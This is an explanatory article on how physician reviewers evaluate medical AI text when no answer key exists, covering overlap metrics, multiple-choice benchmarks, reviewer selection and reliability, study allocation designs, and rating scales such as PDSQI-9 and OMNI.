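# Evaluating medical AI with physician reviewers when there is no answer key

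## Why clinical text cannot be marked against an answer key

Physician review is the usual method for judging the text that medical AI systems write. Doctors read a system's answers to a set of clinical cases and score them, or compare them with another system's answers, and the evaluators combine those judgments into an overall assessment. The method is slow and expensive, but evaluators use it because most clinical text has no single correct version, so a computer cannot mark it against an answer key.

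Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn to write from very large collections of text. In medicine, they can write a few paragraphs in answer to a doctor's question about a patient's treatment, or condense a two-week hospital stay into a discharge summary for the patient and family doctor. They also draft replies to patients' messages about test results, and the "impression" in a radiology report, which is the short interpretation of the images at the end of the report.

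A gold standard is a reference that people accept as correct, so evaluators can mark other answers against it. A reference answer, which is weaker, is one expert's answer used in place of a gold standard. The literature often does not clearly distinguish the two. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Summarization Tasks in the Medical Domain*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2024) note that automatic scoring depends heavily on high-quality reference texts and that people often call these gold standards.

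The other two terms, reliability and validity, describe the marking itself. A method is reliable if an answer gets the same mark when a second reviewer applies the method, or when the first reviewer applies it again a month later. A mark is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, which here is roughly whether the text would serve the patient well. A program that scored discharge summaries by their length would be perfectly reliable but not valid, because a longer summary isn't necessarily better for the patient.

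### One case

A case in *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025) shows where an answer key fails. Someone writes to a hospital about their 88-year-old mother, who hit her head and spent time in intensive care, and asks whether the antibiotics she received there were necessary. According to the hospital's note, her oxygen levels dropped, a chest x-ray showed a developing pneumonia, and she improved after staff started intravenous antibiotics. In a six-sentence reference answer, a clinician recounts this and concludes that the antibiotics were necessary.

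That answer is decent but would work poorly as a key. "Necessary" is a little stronger than the note supports, since patients also improve for other reasons and the excerpt gives no laboratory evidence of infection. A more cautious physician might write that antibiotics were a reasonable response to the x-ray. The grader must then decide, without guidance from the key, whether "reasonable" matches "necessary". The reference answer also contains a small citation error. For the pneumonia, it cites the note's sentence about the drugs instead of the preceding sentence, which reports the x-ray.

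Now suppose that a doctor at the rehabilitation centre asks how to finish the course of antibiotics. One physician would switch the patient to tablets and stop after a fixed number of days. Another would keep the drip going until her oxygen holds steady, given her age. Either plan is defensible, depending on facts that the excerpt leaves out, such as the name of the drug, her allergies and how well her kidneys work. The best answer may well begin by asking for those facts, but a marker using a key that lists only a drug and a number of days couldn't give credit for asking.

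Her other medicines are missing too. If she takes warfarin, a blood thinner, several common antibiotics will strengthen its effect, which is dangerous because she has just had a head injury. A safe answer includes advice to check what else she takes. Leaving that advice out is an omission, meaning the absence of something a safe answer needs. Answer keys are bad at catching omissions because a key lists only what its author thought of. If the author didn't think of warfarin, an answer that doesn't mention it loses no marks.

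Errors also differ in seriousness. A wrong date for the x-ray harms nobody, while a dose meant for healthy kidneys might seriously harm an 88-year-old, yet a key that deducts one point for each gives them equal weight. Answer keys also go out of date. Recommended courses of antibiotics for pneumonia have become shorter, so current advice would be wrong according to a key based on an older guideline. Physicians disagree on several of these points, which is a problem for any method that relies on them, but they can at least recognize that these points require judgment.

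### Word overlap and embeddings

Researchers have tried to keep using a reference answer by measuring how closely a system's text resembles it. The best-known family of such scores, ROUGE, counts shared words, and its simplest version compares single words. Precision is the share of the system's words that also occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that the system reproduced, and the F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

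A reference answer written by a radiologist might read "No evidence of pulmonary embolism", meaning that no clot is blocking the arteries of the lungs.

| System's text | Shared words | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of pulmonary embolism | 4 | 4/4 | 4/5 | 0.89 |
| The scan shows no clot in the lungs | 1 | 1/8 | 1/5 | 0.15 |

The first text means the opposite of the reference but scores nearly full marks, while the second is right and scores almost nothing. Counting pairs of neighbouring words instead does not help, because the false report still gets 0.86 and the true one falls to zero. *RadSight* (2026), a paper on AI reading of radiology images, rejects overlap scores because they give a negation no more weight than any other word, and because they penalise "heart enlargement" where the reference has "cardiomegaly", the technical term for the same thing.

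Embedding-based metrics deal with the second fault. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that depends on the surrounding words. Words used in similar ways get similar embeddings. BERTScore, the most common of these metrics, matches words in the two texts by how similar their embeddings are rather than by spelling, so "clot" can get credit for matching "embolism".

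Comparing embeddings largely leaves the first fault in place. "Effusion" (a build-up of fluid) and "no effusion" describe the same abnormality in the same organ in nearly the same words, so their embeddings may well be close. *RadSEM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to confusing related statements with compatible ones. Its metric uses a language model to split both reports into single findings, and gives no credit to any pair that could not both be true of one patient. In 597 of 599 cases, it scored a reworded report that kept the meaning above one that reversed it. This is a real fix for radiology findings, but the metric still measures agreement with one reference report, so any errors or omissions in that report carry over into the score.

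Both kinds of score are less reliable on longer texts. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) compared them with the verdicts of a language model that marked some 31,000 outputs on each of two tasks. On short exam answers, where the key averaged 3.4 words, a randomly chosen output that the model accepted scored higher than one it rejected 87% of the time for embeddings and 84% for word overlap. On texts with references of about 82 words, the figures fell to 73% and 63%, where chance would give 50%. The two tasks differed in more than length, so length may not explain the whole drop, but a discharge summary is usually much longer than 82 words.

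Automated metrics have a mixed record of agreeing with human judgment. In 2024, Croxford, Gao and colleagues compared ten metrics with clinicians' scores for diagnoses that ChatGPT had drawn from hospital notes (*Development of a Human Evaluation Framework and Correlation with Automated Metrics*). ROUGE had a correlation of 0.11 with the clinicians' scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The best metric, a version of BERTScore with medical vocabulary, reached 0.19. Soni and Demner-Fushman found closer agreement on an easier task, ranking 28 systems by their answers to 100 patients' questions. They compared the metrics' rankings with one based on three medical students' judgments. BERTScore put about 78% of all pairs of systems in the same order as the students did, and single-word ROUGE about 72% (converted from rank correlations of 0.56 and 0.44). When they replaced the clinicians'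 reference answers with sentences from the hospital note, BERTScore's correlation turned negative. An evaluator with dozens of candidate systems and a good set of reference answers can therefore reasonably use such a metric to discard the weakest systems, but not to determine whether a particular reply to a patient is safe.

### What multiple-choice exams measure

The other way to keep an answer key is to ask only questions with known answers. The standard example is MedQA, a set of four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Its English test set has 1,273 questions. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) makes a fair case for MedQA, which is that every model gets the same questions, options and scoring rule. The paper does not treat MedQA as a comprehensive measure of clinical reasoning.

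An exam of this type measures whether a model knows a wide range of medicine and can pick the best of four options when the question supplies the relevant facts. It still separates weak models from strong ones, but it leaves little room to distinguish the best. The fourteen models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested scored from 67.5% to 94.7% on MedQA, and the confidence intervals of the top four overlapped, so the test could not rank them. In another 2026 study, reported in TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.4% on 500 MedQA questions, three to nine points ahead of the other systems. By September, four newer models had scored between 99.1% and 100% on 660 questions, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*. Only six questions separated first from last, and the company that ran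 the test also makes the model that came first.

When margins are that thin, faults in the key start to matter. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's main comparison, all twelve models got the same 107 questions wrong, out of 3,076 from four benchmarks. On 94 of these, at least eight models gave the same "wrong" answer. A newer model used to audit the keys flagged 65 of the 107 as wrong, outdated or ambiguous. No clinicians checked those results, and models trained on similar text can share a mistake, so the count is only a reason to review the questions. Dropping every doubtful question did not change the models' ranking.

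A more serious objection is that exam questions come with a list of possible answers. Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025) point out in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* that users expect these systems to produce an answer, and that clinicians aren't given four options to choose from. Not all clinicians' questions resemble exam recall, either. When Nananukul and Kejriwal gave the twelve models the questions from three of their benchmarks without the options, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. They conclude that a substantial part of an exam score reflects skill at using the options, either by eliminating implausible ones or by recognising the right one.

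This is probably true, but the size of the drop needs careful interpretation. One of their questions asks for "the true statement" about a particular milk tooth. Only one of the four options matches the key, but without the options the question has dozens of true answers, and a marker using the key will reject nearly all of them. Some of the lost 31 points must therefore come from true answers being marked wrong because they don't match the key, which is the problem that led evaluators to use multiple choice.

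The questions are public, so models may have memorized some of them, but this is a smaller concern than one might expect. The strongest models could reconstruct about a quarter of the hidden questions from the answer options alone. Models scored 7.4 points higher on questions they could reconstruct, but easy questions are plausibly also easier to reconstruct. Most correct answers came on questions the models could not reconstruct.

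### Tasks that do have a key

Some clinical tasks do have an answer key. A request for the latest potassium result in a record has one correct answer. Checking a prescription against a dose limit takes only arithmetic. For example, an adult who takes one gram of paracetamol every four hours takes six grams a day, which is over the usual limit of four. Evaluators should mark such tasks against the key, because physicians would be slower, cost more and make more mistakes.

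Many documents contain both facts that an evaluator can check and content that only a clinician can judge. A discharge summary, for example, includes doses, dates and test results that can be checked against the record, along with an account of the illness that requires clinical judgment. Radiology reports also have a checkable part. *RadSight* scores them partly by whether the generated report names the same conditions as the dataset's labels, regardless of wording.

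Even when a clinical question has an answer key, the key may be wrong. MedCalc-Bench is a public test in which a model reads a patient's history and calculates a standard medical score, such as the patient's risk of bleeding. Numerical answers count as correct if they fall within 5% of the reference value. The test's makers used earlier language models to match patients to calculators and extract the facts from each history, so that they could build it at scale. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) had a newer model audit the 1,047 reference values in the test set. It flagged 279 of them (26.6%) as clinically suspect. Physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed cases by hand, and agreed with the original value in 10 and with a recomputed value in 37.

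Some of the causes Ye and colleagues list are plain mistakes, such as misread values and scoring scripts that departed from the published rules. Others resemble the problems in the case of the 88-year-old. Some histories lacked a fact the score requires, and some scores are defined differently in different versions of a guideline. When a fact was missing, Ye and colleagues made "unknown" a correct answer. Their remedy was to repair the key, and physicians reviewed only the disputed cases.

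### Substitutes for a key

For the rest of clinical text, evaluators use expert scores, expert comparisons and measured consequences. To score answers, physicians mark each one on a fixed scale or against a list of criteria written for that case. To compare them, a physician reads two answers to the same case and says which is better, usually without knowing who wrote them. Kocaman and colleagues used such comparisons for summaries, extracted information and research questions, and the doctors mostly preferred a small medical model to GPT-4o; three of the four authors work for the company that built the small model. Language models now do some of this scoring and comparing in place of physicians. Evaluators can also measure consequences, such as whether doctors who use the system make better decisions or whether patients come to less harm. These measurements are closest to what evaluators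 most want to know, but they take the most time and require the most patients.

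## Choosing the cases and the reviewers

The evaluator has to choose the cases and the reviewers before anyone scores an answer, and later statistical analysis can't make up for a poor choice of either. A system that does well on straightforward questions about common drugs may still mishandle the 88-year-old's antibiotics, and an answer that a lung specialist finds lacking in detail may suit her family doctor.

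### Sources of cases

Exam-style questions are the easiest cases to collect and a fair test of medical knowledge, but they do little to distinguish good systems from one another, even when physicians mark the answers. In *Beyond accuracy*, a study of advice for women who have recently given birth, three experts gave high scores to most answers to guideline-based questions. They agreed poorly on correctness and safety, probably because the answers differed so little. Answers to real consultations differed more, and the experts found them easier to tell apart.

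A physician who writes a case can build in the difficulty she wants to test. She might list warfarin among an 88-year-old's medicines and then ask only about antibiotics, to see whether the system connects the two. A newly written case also can't have been in any model's training data. But written cases tend to include little beyond the relevant facts, whereas real records are long, repetitive and incomplete. Of the 31 studies reviewed in *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, 21 used invented or curated cases, which may overstate how well the models perform. Only 45 of the 187 studies in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* clearly used real patient data. The size of any overstatement is hard to estimate, because studies of real text often set different tasks. *Applications of natural language processing and large language models in sports injury* covers six studies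 of real clinical text and 17 of constructed questions, but the six focused on predictions, such as which scan or operation to recommend, so their results can't be compared directly with those of the other 17.

Adversarial cases are written to make a system fail. For example, a parent might ask for a child's dose while quoting the adult one, or a user might reject correct advice three times to see whether the system changes its answer. One failure proves that the system can fail in that way. The failure rate is much less informative because it depends on how hard the case's author tried. Comparing failure rates can also be unfair to one system. If the author tested prompts on system A and kept those that made it fail, A will look worse than B, even if the same effort would have made B fail just as often.

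Logged queries are ones people typed into a product for their own reasons. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where clinicians enter their own questions and choose between the answers of two unnamed models. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had made 1,571 such choices. Only about a third of the queries resembled the factual recall that MedQA tests. Another third concerned treatment and guidelines, often for a particular patient, and about a fifth were cases to diagnose. The rest included requests to explain an illness to a patient or to draft a template for a clinic note. These shares are approximate because a small language model sorted the queries. In about 20% of conversations, the clinician replied to the models at least once before choosing, which a single-question test cannot reproduce. Some queries were also far rougher than anything a case author would write,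 such as one that consisted only of "bipolar 8".

A log records what one product's users ask, which is narrower than what clinicians need to know. MedArena asks its users to leave out identifying patient information, so it contains few complex cases with full records. A small number of enthusiasts contributed many of the comparisons, while most users contributed only a few. Some users probably came to test the models, since the site exists to compare them. One query describes a 62-year-old woman with a drooping face and slurred speech and asks for diagnoses, immediate management, imaging and prevention, which reads more like an exam question than one from a busy ward.

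Users also adapt to a product. If a tool handles drug doses well and long cases badly, its users learn to ask it about doses, and a test drawn from its log will consist mostly of dose questions. That test will barely measure a rival system's advantage on long cases. The bias is worse if the first product's developers also tuned it on the same log. An evaluator can reduce the bias by pooling logs from several products, or by asking a group of clinicians to write down every question that comes up in a week, whether or not they would have asked an AI tool.

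### What public benchmarks contain

Many evaluators take their cases from public benchmarks, usually without knowing what the benchmarks contain. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label most of the consumer health questions in six such benchmarks, 18,707 in all, by topic, type of patient and purpose. The questions came from search engines, a medical forum, prompts built on fitness-tracker data, and HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 simulated health conversations. Two physicians checked the labels on 80 questions and found 97% reasonable.

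The mix of questions differs greatly from what doctors see. Managing a chronic disease was the purpose of 5.5% of the questions but is the main reason for 39% of visits to US doctors' offices. For preventive care, the figures were 2.7% and 23%. Only new symptoms made up the same share of both, at 24%. Laboratory results appeared in 5.2% of the questions, and text copied from a medical record in 0.6%. Suicidal thoughts came up in 73 questions, but 62 of those were forum posts and only nine came from HealthBench or the fitness-tracker prompts. A chatbot could therefore score well on all six benchmarks without being tested on how it talks to a suicidal user over several turns.

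Some of these contrasts are weaker than they look. Only 4.6% of the questions were labeled as concerning people over 65, but the labels relied on clues in the text, and a search query that gives no age, such as "symptoms of gout", counts as adult by default. Doctors' visits are also an imperfect comparison, because people may ask a chatbot about things they wouldn't book an appointment for. The fitness-tracker prompts distort the totals too, since 857 invented cases, each split into three or five prompts, make up 17% of the questions. But removing them raises the share of chronic disease only to 6.7%, so that gap remains. Rajkomar and colleagues claim only that the benchmarks provide little evidence about whether models do worse on the missing topics.

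If 0.39% of queries involve suicidal thoughts, as in these benchmarks, a random sample of 100 queries has about a two-in-three chance of containing none. An evaluator who cares about rare, dangerous cases therefore has to include extra ones deliberately. The evaluator then needs to report the results for those cases separately or weight them to match how common such cases are in practice, because a plain average over the enlarged sample would not represent any real population of users. Several prompts about one patient should count as one case, since a system that misreads the patient once will often do so again.

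### Who reviews, and how many

*The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviews 71 studies in which people judged health-related answers from language models. ("Reliability" here mostly means whether readers can trust the answers, not whether reviewers agree.) In 51 of the studies, all the reviewers were clinicians from a single specialty. Five studies used clinicians from several specialties, nine combined clinicians with others such as patients or students, and three used no clinicians at all. Forty-seven studies had five reviewers or fewer, and 22 of those had only one or two.

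The review gives no count of the studies that reported inter-rater reliability, meaning how consistently different reviewers judged the same answers. *Assessing the information quality of AI-generated patient educational materials for diabetes* (Song, Makhdzir and colleagues, 2026) counted this in a narrower field. Of 24 studies, ten gave a statistic for agreement, five described a process such as discussion without giving a number, and nine reported nothing or said that it did not apply. Readers of the fourteen studies without a statistic cannot tell whether a second panel would have reached the same result.

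How many reviewers each answer needs depends on how much they differ. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, five reviewers scored 252 answers about diabetic kidney disease. For accuracy, the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers, was 0.65 for a single reviewer and 0.90 for the average of all five. A standard formula connects the two figures. If one reviewer's ICC is r, the average of k reviewers has an ICC of

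kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.647, averaging the scores of two reviewers gives a reliability of 0.79, three give 0.85 and five give 0.90. The second and third reviewers add 0.20, while the fourth and fifth add only about 0.06, so three is a reasonable default when single reviewers are this consistent. The formula assumes that reviewers make their errors independently. If all five had learned the same outdated guideline, averaging their scores would not reveal the error.

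### Specialty matching

A specialty-matched reviewer is a physician who practises in the case's field. The main reason to use one is to catch errors that look fine to everyone else. A cardiologist is more likely to know that a recommendation changed last year, or that a plausible combination of drugs is dangerous in one type of heart failure. Omissions are especially hard for reviewers from other fields to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong. But specialists may hold answers to the standards of a referral hospital, and a family doctor may be the better judge of whether advice is usable in a ten-minute appointment.

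There is little direct evidence on whether physicians disagree less when judging cases in their own field. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, examined 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether answers met set criteria, and found no sign of this effect (p = 0.40). But they had to guess each physician's field. They had a language model assign a specialty to each case, then gave each physician the most common specialty among the cases that physician had graded. On average, that specialty covered only about 42% of a physician's cases. Many of the "matched" judgments must have come from physicians in some other field, which would hide a real effect. Borgohain and Mariathas call the test underpowered.

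I would add a more basic problem, which better data on specialties would not solve: the test measures disagreement, not correctness.

Matching reviewers to cases by specialty could improve the verdicts while leaving the disagreement rate unchanged, or even raising it. Two generalists who both miss an error will agree, but if a specialist replaces one of them and catches the error, the reviewers will disagree.

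A more direct check is to have a specialist score answers again without seeing the first scores. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, an anaesthesiologist did this for 25 answers to patients' questions and agreed with the existing scores on 24. However, nearly all the study's answers had received the same score, so two careless reviewers would also have agreed most of the time. After correction for chance, the confidence interval for agreement ran from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). An evaluator who can't afford specialists throughout could run this check on a varied sample of perhaps 50 answers, including some with known errors, and recruit more specialists if the first ones catch errors that the generalists miss.

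### The reader's role

The evidence that a reviewer's role matters is stronger. Phadke, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions*, used three versions of the impression for each of 200 CT reports from a cancer centre. The radiologist who read the scan wrote the first, a model trained on those radiologists' past reports wrote the second, and GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model, wrote the third. The four original radiologists, three independent radiologists, and three oncologists, who use such reports to treat patients, then chose the version they preferred without knowing who or what had written it. The table shows how often each version came first, calculated from the differences the paper reports.

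| Readers | Choices | Radiologist's version | Custom model | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original radiologists | 200 | 52.5% | 43.5% | 4.0% |
| Independent radiologists | 240 | 42.5% | 43.8% | 13.8% |
| Oncologists | 240 | 30.4% | 35.8% | 33.8% |

Radiologists alone would have rejected GPT-4.1, while oncologists alone would have called the result a three-way tie. Length probably explains much of this difference. GPT-4.1's impressions averaged 75 words, compared with 41 for the radiologists' own, and both groups of radiologists rated GPT-4.1's at about 1.3 out of 3 for conciseness. The oncologists, who did not rate conciseness, found the longer impressions slightly clearer but no more useful.

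The study used only three oncologists, too few to represent their profession. The original radiologists judged their own reports and may have recognised their phrasing, even after at least six months. They may also have liked the custom model partly because it had learned to write like them. Rad AI, which makes the custom model, funded the work and employed several of the authors. None of these weaknesses easily explains why the oncologists differed so much from the independent radiologists, who had no reports of their own in the test. An earlier study of chest x-rays, which Phadke and colleagues cite, found a similar split. Referring physicians thought GPT-4's impressions were more coherent and less harmful than the radiologists', while radiologists rated GPT-4's worse on every measure.

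Evaluators should recruit reviewers from the people who will use the text, and ask each group only about what it is qualified to judge. Radiologists can judge whether an impression matches the scan findings, and oncologists can judge whether it helps them decide on treatment. For advice to patients, clinicians should judge whether it is safe, and patients should judge whether they understand it. Evaluators often get this wrong. Yang and colleagues point to studies in which clinicians rated how comprehensible or empathetic an answer was, and only three of the 24 diabetes studies that Song and colleagues reviewed involved patients or members of the public.

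### Training, blinding and workload

In training, reviewers usually score a few practice answers, then compare their scores and discuss the differences. Yang and colleagues recommend it because reviewers otherwise interpret vague scales according to their own experience. Phadke and colleagues deliberately left it out because they wanted clinicians' unprompted views. If a study aims to find out what oncologists like, training them to agree destroys that information. But reviewers who count dangerous errors need a common understanding of "dangerous". Even then, the practice session should settle what each score means without teaching reviewers which style of answer the evaluator prefers, because agreement produced that way is weak evidence of quality.

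Blinding means hiding from the reviewer which system or person wrote an answer. It takes little effort, yet only six of the 24 diabetes studies reported doing it fully, and 24 of the 31 infectious-disease studies did not do it at all. Even with the name removed, reviewers may recognise a system from the length of its answers, its headings or the way it cites sources. *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions* hid the models' names but acknowledged that some models might have a recognisable style. An evaluator can put all answers into the same format, though heavy editing changes the answers being tested. A simpler safeguard is to ask reviewers at the end to guess which system wrote each answer, since guesses well above chance would show that the blinding failed.

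Reviewers should be independent, which means that they score without consulting one another and have no stake in the result. *Evaluation of the accuracy of large language models*, a study of questions about bone cancer, met both conditions by using two specialists who had not helped write the questions or test the models, and who scored randomly coded answers without communicating. Reviewers can be less independent when a company pays them to judge its own product, so ideally a separate group should choose and pay them. An hourly rate also avoids the incentive to rush that a fee per answer creates.

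Time per item is a useful check on whether reviewers did the work. On MedArena, clinicians comparing two answers to questions they had written themselves took 2.5 minutes on average, with a median of 55 seconds. A reviewer who has to read an unfamiliar patient's record first will need longer. The two reviewers in the bilingual study each scored 6,600 answers, which would take 110 hours at one minute per answer. Evaluators should record the time spent on each item and repeat a few answers within the set to see whether a tired reviewer gives the same answer the same score twice.

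### A worked allocation

Suppose an evaluator has 100 cases, four systems and enough money for three reviewers per answer. The systems produce 400 answers, which makes 1,200 ratings. Suppose also that reading a case takes five minutes and judging each answer takes two.

In the simplest plan, the same three reviewers rate every answer. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, three reviewers did this for 900 answers about mouth cancer, giving 2,700 ratings in total. With 100 cases and four answers to each, each reviewer would need about 22 hours, which is a lot to ask of a practising physician. The evaluator could instead recruit twelve reviewers and divide them into four teams of three, with each team rating all four answers to 25 cases. Each reviewer would then give 100 ratings in about five and a half hours, and the total would stay at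 65 hours.

It might seem equally fair to give each team one system and have it read that system's answers to all 100 cases. Each reviewer still gives 100 ratings, but no reviewer sees more than one answer to any case. The trouble is that some reviewers are stricter than others. A score can be written roughly as

score = quality of the answer + leniency of the reviewer + reviewer's view of the case + chance.

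When one reviewer scores two answers to the same case, the reviewer's leniency and view of the case affect both scores equally, so they cancel out when the scores are compared. They don't cancel out when a separate team scores each system. If leniency varies between reviewers with a standard deviation of half a point on a five-point scale, and each team has three reviewers, two equally good systems will typically end up about 0.4 points apart (0.5 × √(2/3)) because of who was on each team. Adding more cases won't reduce this gap, because the same teams will score the new ones. Half a point is an assumption, but reviewers do differ a lot. In *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology*, differences between reviewers accounted for 15% to 45% of the variation in scores.

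A better version of the split plan gives every reviewer 25 answers from each system, all from different cases. Each reviewer's leniency then affects the four systems equally, and the overall averages are nearly as trustworthy as when reviewers see all four answers. But the evaluator still can't tell which system did best on a particular case. If one physician gives system A's plan for the 88-year-old a 4 and another gives system B's plan a 3, the difference may only reflect the second physician's distrust of an early switch to tablets. The evaluator also can't work out from the scores which answer each reviewer preferred. This plan takes longer too, because reviewers read cases 1,200 times in total instead of 300, which raises the reviewing time from 65 hours to 140.

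When a reviewer sees all four answers to a case, a decent answer looks worse beside an excellent one, and the reviewer may start to recognise a system's style after a dozen cases. The evaluator should shuffle the order of the answers for each case and each reviewer, so that no system always comes first. It also helps to give all twelve reviewers the same five cases, which adds 180 ratings but lets the evaluator compare strictness across the four teams, which otherwise never read the same answers.

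## Scoring answers on rating scales

Evaluators usually record reviewers' judgments on a rating scale, which is a fixed set of ordered scores, often 1 to 5. Reviewers score every answer on several dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity. The same scale applies to every case, unlike a rubric, which has criteria specific to one case.

Scoring dimensions separately shows where an answer falls short and may also make reviewers more consistent. In *QNOTE* (2014), which tested a scale for clinical notes, agreement between reviewers was 0.82 for the itemised score and 0.24 for a single overall score. Part of that gap probably arises because an error on one item has little effect on a total of many items.

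### Building PDSQI-9

The Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, or PDQI-9, dates from 2012 and was designed for notes written by physicians. Reviewers score a note from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely") on nine qualities: up to date, accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct, synthesised and internally consistent. A "synthesised" note shows an understanding of the patient's condition and doesn't just list facts. Totals run from 9 to 45. Researchers later used PDQI-9 on AI text. In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, one team member scored the model's notes for 14 cases.

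For each quality, PDQI-9 describes an ideal note but not a note that deserves a 2 or a 3. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, a study of US Veterans Affairs clinics, left out the quality "useful" because even the ideal, defined as "extremely relevant", was too ambiguous to score. The remedy is to write anchors, which are short descriptions of what earns each score.

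*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes PDSQI-9, which adapts PDQI-9 to summaries that language models write from patient records. A panel of nine physicians, software developers, data scientists and other specialists first listed the errors such models make, including invented facts, omissions and irrelevant detail. They dropped "up to date" and "internally consistent", which they thought other items covered. They added one item on citations and another on stigmatising language, such as "she is refusing to wear oxygen" for a patient who can't tolerate it.

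The panel then wrote the anchors. In those for thoroughness, they separated "pertinent" omissions, which would change what the reader does, from "potentially pertinent" ones, which are useful to know but wouldn't change it. If a consultant asks the family doctor to order a bone scan, omitting the request is pertinent. If the consultant has already ordered the scan, omitting it is only potentially pertinent. A summary with no omissions of either kind scores 5, one with only potentially pertinent omissions scores 4, and one with a single pertinent omission scores 3. A summary with one pertinent omission and several potentially pertinent ones scores 2, and one with more than one pertinent omission scores 1. Two reviewers who notice the same omissions and classify them the same way should therefore give the same score.

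In the last round, three senior physicians on the panel tried out the scale, and the panel revised it until all three agreed on the definitions. So this pilot couldn't show whether the anchors made sense to people outside the panel. The later reviewers provided a better test, although the same three physicians trained them.

### Testing PDSQI-9

Five junior and two senior physicians made 779 evaluations, which typically took about ten minutes each. The paper gives this figure as the number of summaries, but the collection held 200. The table shows the median score for each item and two measures of reliability. The ICC measures the reliability of the average of five reviewers' scores, while Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between individual reviewers, corrected for chance.

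| Item | What the reviewer judges | Median | ICC | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited | Each statement has a correct citation | 4 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Accurate | Statements match the source notes | 5 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Thorough | Nothing pertinent is missing | 4 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| Useful | Content and detail suit the reader | 3 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Organized | Order and grouping are logical | 3 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
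| Comprehensible | The language is clear | 5 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Succinct | There is no redundancy | 4 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Synthesized | Facts form a clinical picture | 3 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Stigmatizing | Stigmatising language is present | yes/no | – | – |

Overall, the ICC was 0.867 and alpha was 0.575. The ICC is higher mainly because it measures the reliability of five reviewers' average score. Converted to a single reviewer, it is about 0.57, nearly the same as alpha. An evaluator who plans to have one physician read each summary should therefore expect reliability of about 0.57.

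Reviewers agreed most on citations and redundancy, which they could largely check by counting, and less on items that required clinical judgment. To score the "synthesized" item, they first had to decide whether the notes contained anything for the model to synthesise, and they were unanimous on that for only 8.5% of 117 summaries.

A scale also needs construct validity, meaning evidence that its scores behave as they should if they measure the intended quality. To test this, the researchers asked GPT-4o for good summaries and told two weaker models to make mistakes. PDSQI-9 separated the best summaries from the worst (p < 0.001). This was an easy test, partly because the instructions for good summaries followed the scale's items, and it doesn't show that the scale can separate two strong systems. Scores for thoroughness, brevity and organisation also fell as the source notes got longer,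 which is plausible, though the correlations were weak (−0.19 to −0.31). None of the tests checked whether doctors make better decisions with a high-scoring summary.

### From QUEST to OMNI

An earlier attempt at standardisation covered all medical text. In *A Framework for Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare*, Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024) reviewed 142 studies and sorted what those studies measured into 17 dimensions. They grouped the dimensions under five headings whose initials spell QUEST: quality of information, understanding and reasoning, expression style, safety, and the user's trust in the model. Quality of information alone has seven dimensions, including accuracy, relevance and currency.

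QUEST also sets out a procedure in which evaluators choose the dimensions that suit the task, train the reviewers and measure their agreement. If agreement is poor, they revise the guidelines, retrain the reviewers and repeat the scoring until agreement reaches a target, such as a kappa of 0.7. For clinical uses, Tam and colleagues recommend at least 130 outputs and six reviewers. They based the sample size on the upper range of earlier studies rather than on how precise a result needs to be. QUEST also leaves each team to write its own anchors, so two teams can both follow it and still produce scores that are not comparable.

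The Belgian study *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert, 2026) followed QUEST's planning steps but moved far from its original list, ending up with 94 yes/no questions about layout and content and one overall score from 1 to 4. Thirty-one clinicians used them on summaries of 30 discharge letters. They rated nearly 70% of the summaries good or very good overall, but judged only 68% of the medication items correct and complete. Even with yes/no questions, reviewers disagreed about which drugs the model's instruction to "show temporary medication" covered.

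The most ambitious successor is OMNI, which Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues presented in October 2026 in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*. They call it a rubric, but it is a rating scale because the same ten dimensions apply to every case: accuracy, safety, recognition of uncertainty, completeness, clarity, empathy, awareness of context, referencing, following instructions and avoiding coercion. The first draft had six broader dimensions, scored from −10 to +10. A panel of 23 experts split up the dimensions and replaced the scores with four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They left out a neutral option so that reviewers had to take a side, but allowed "not applicable".

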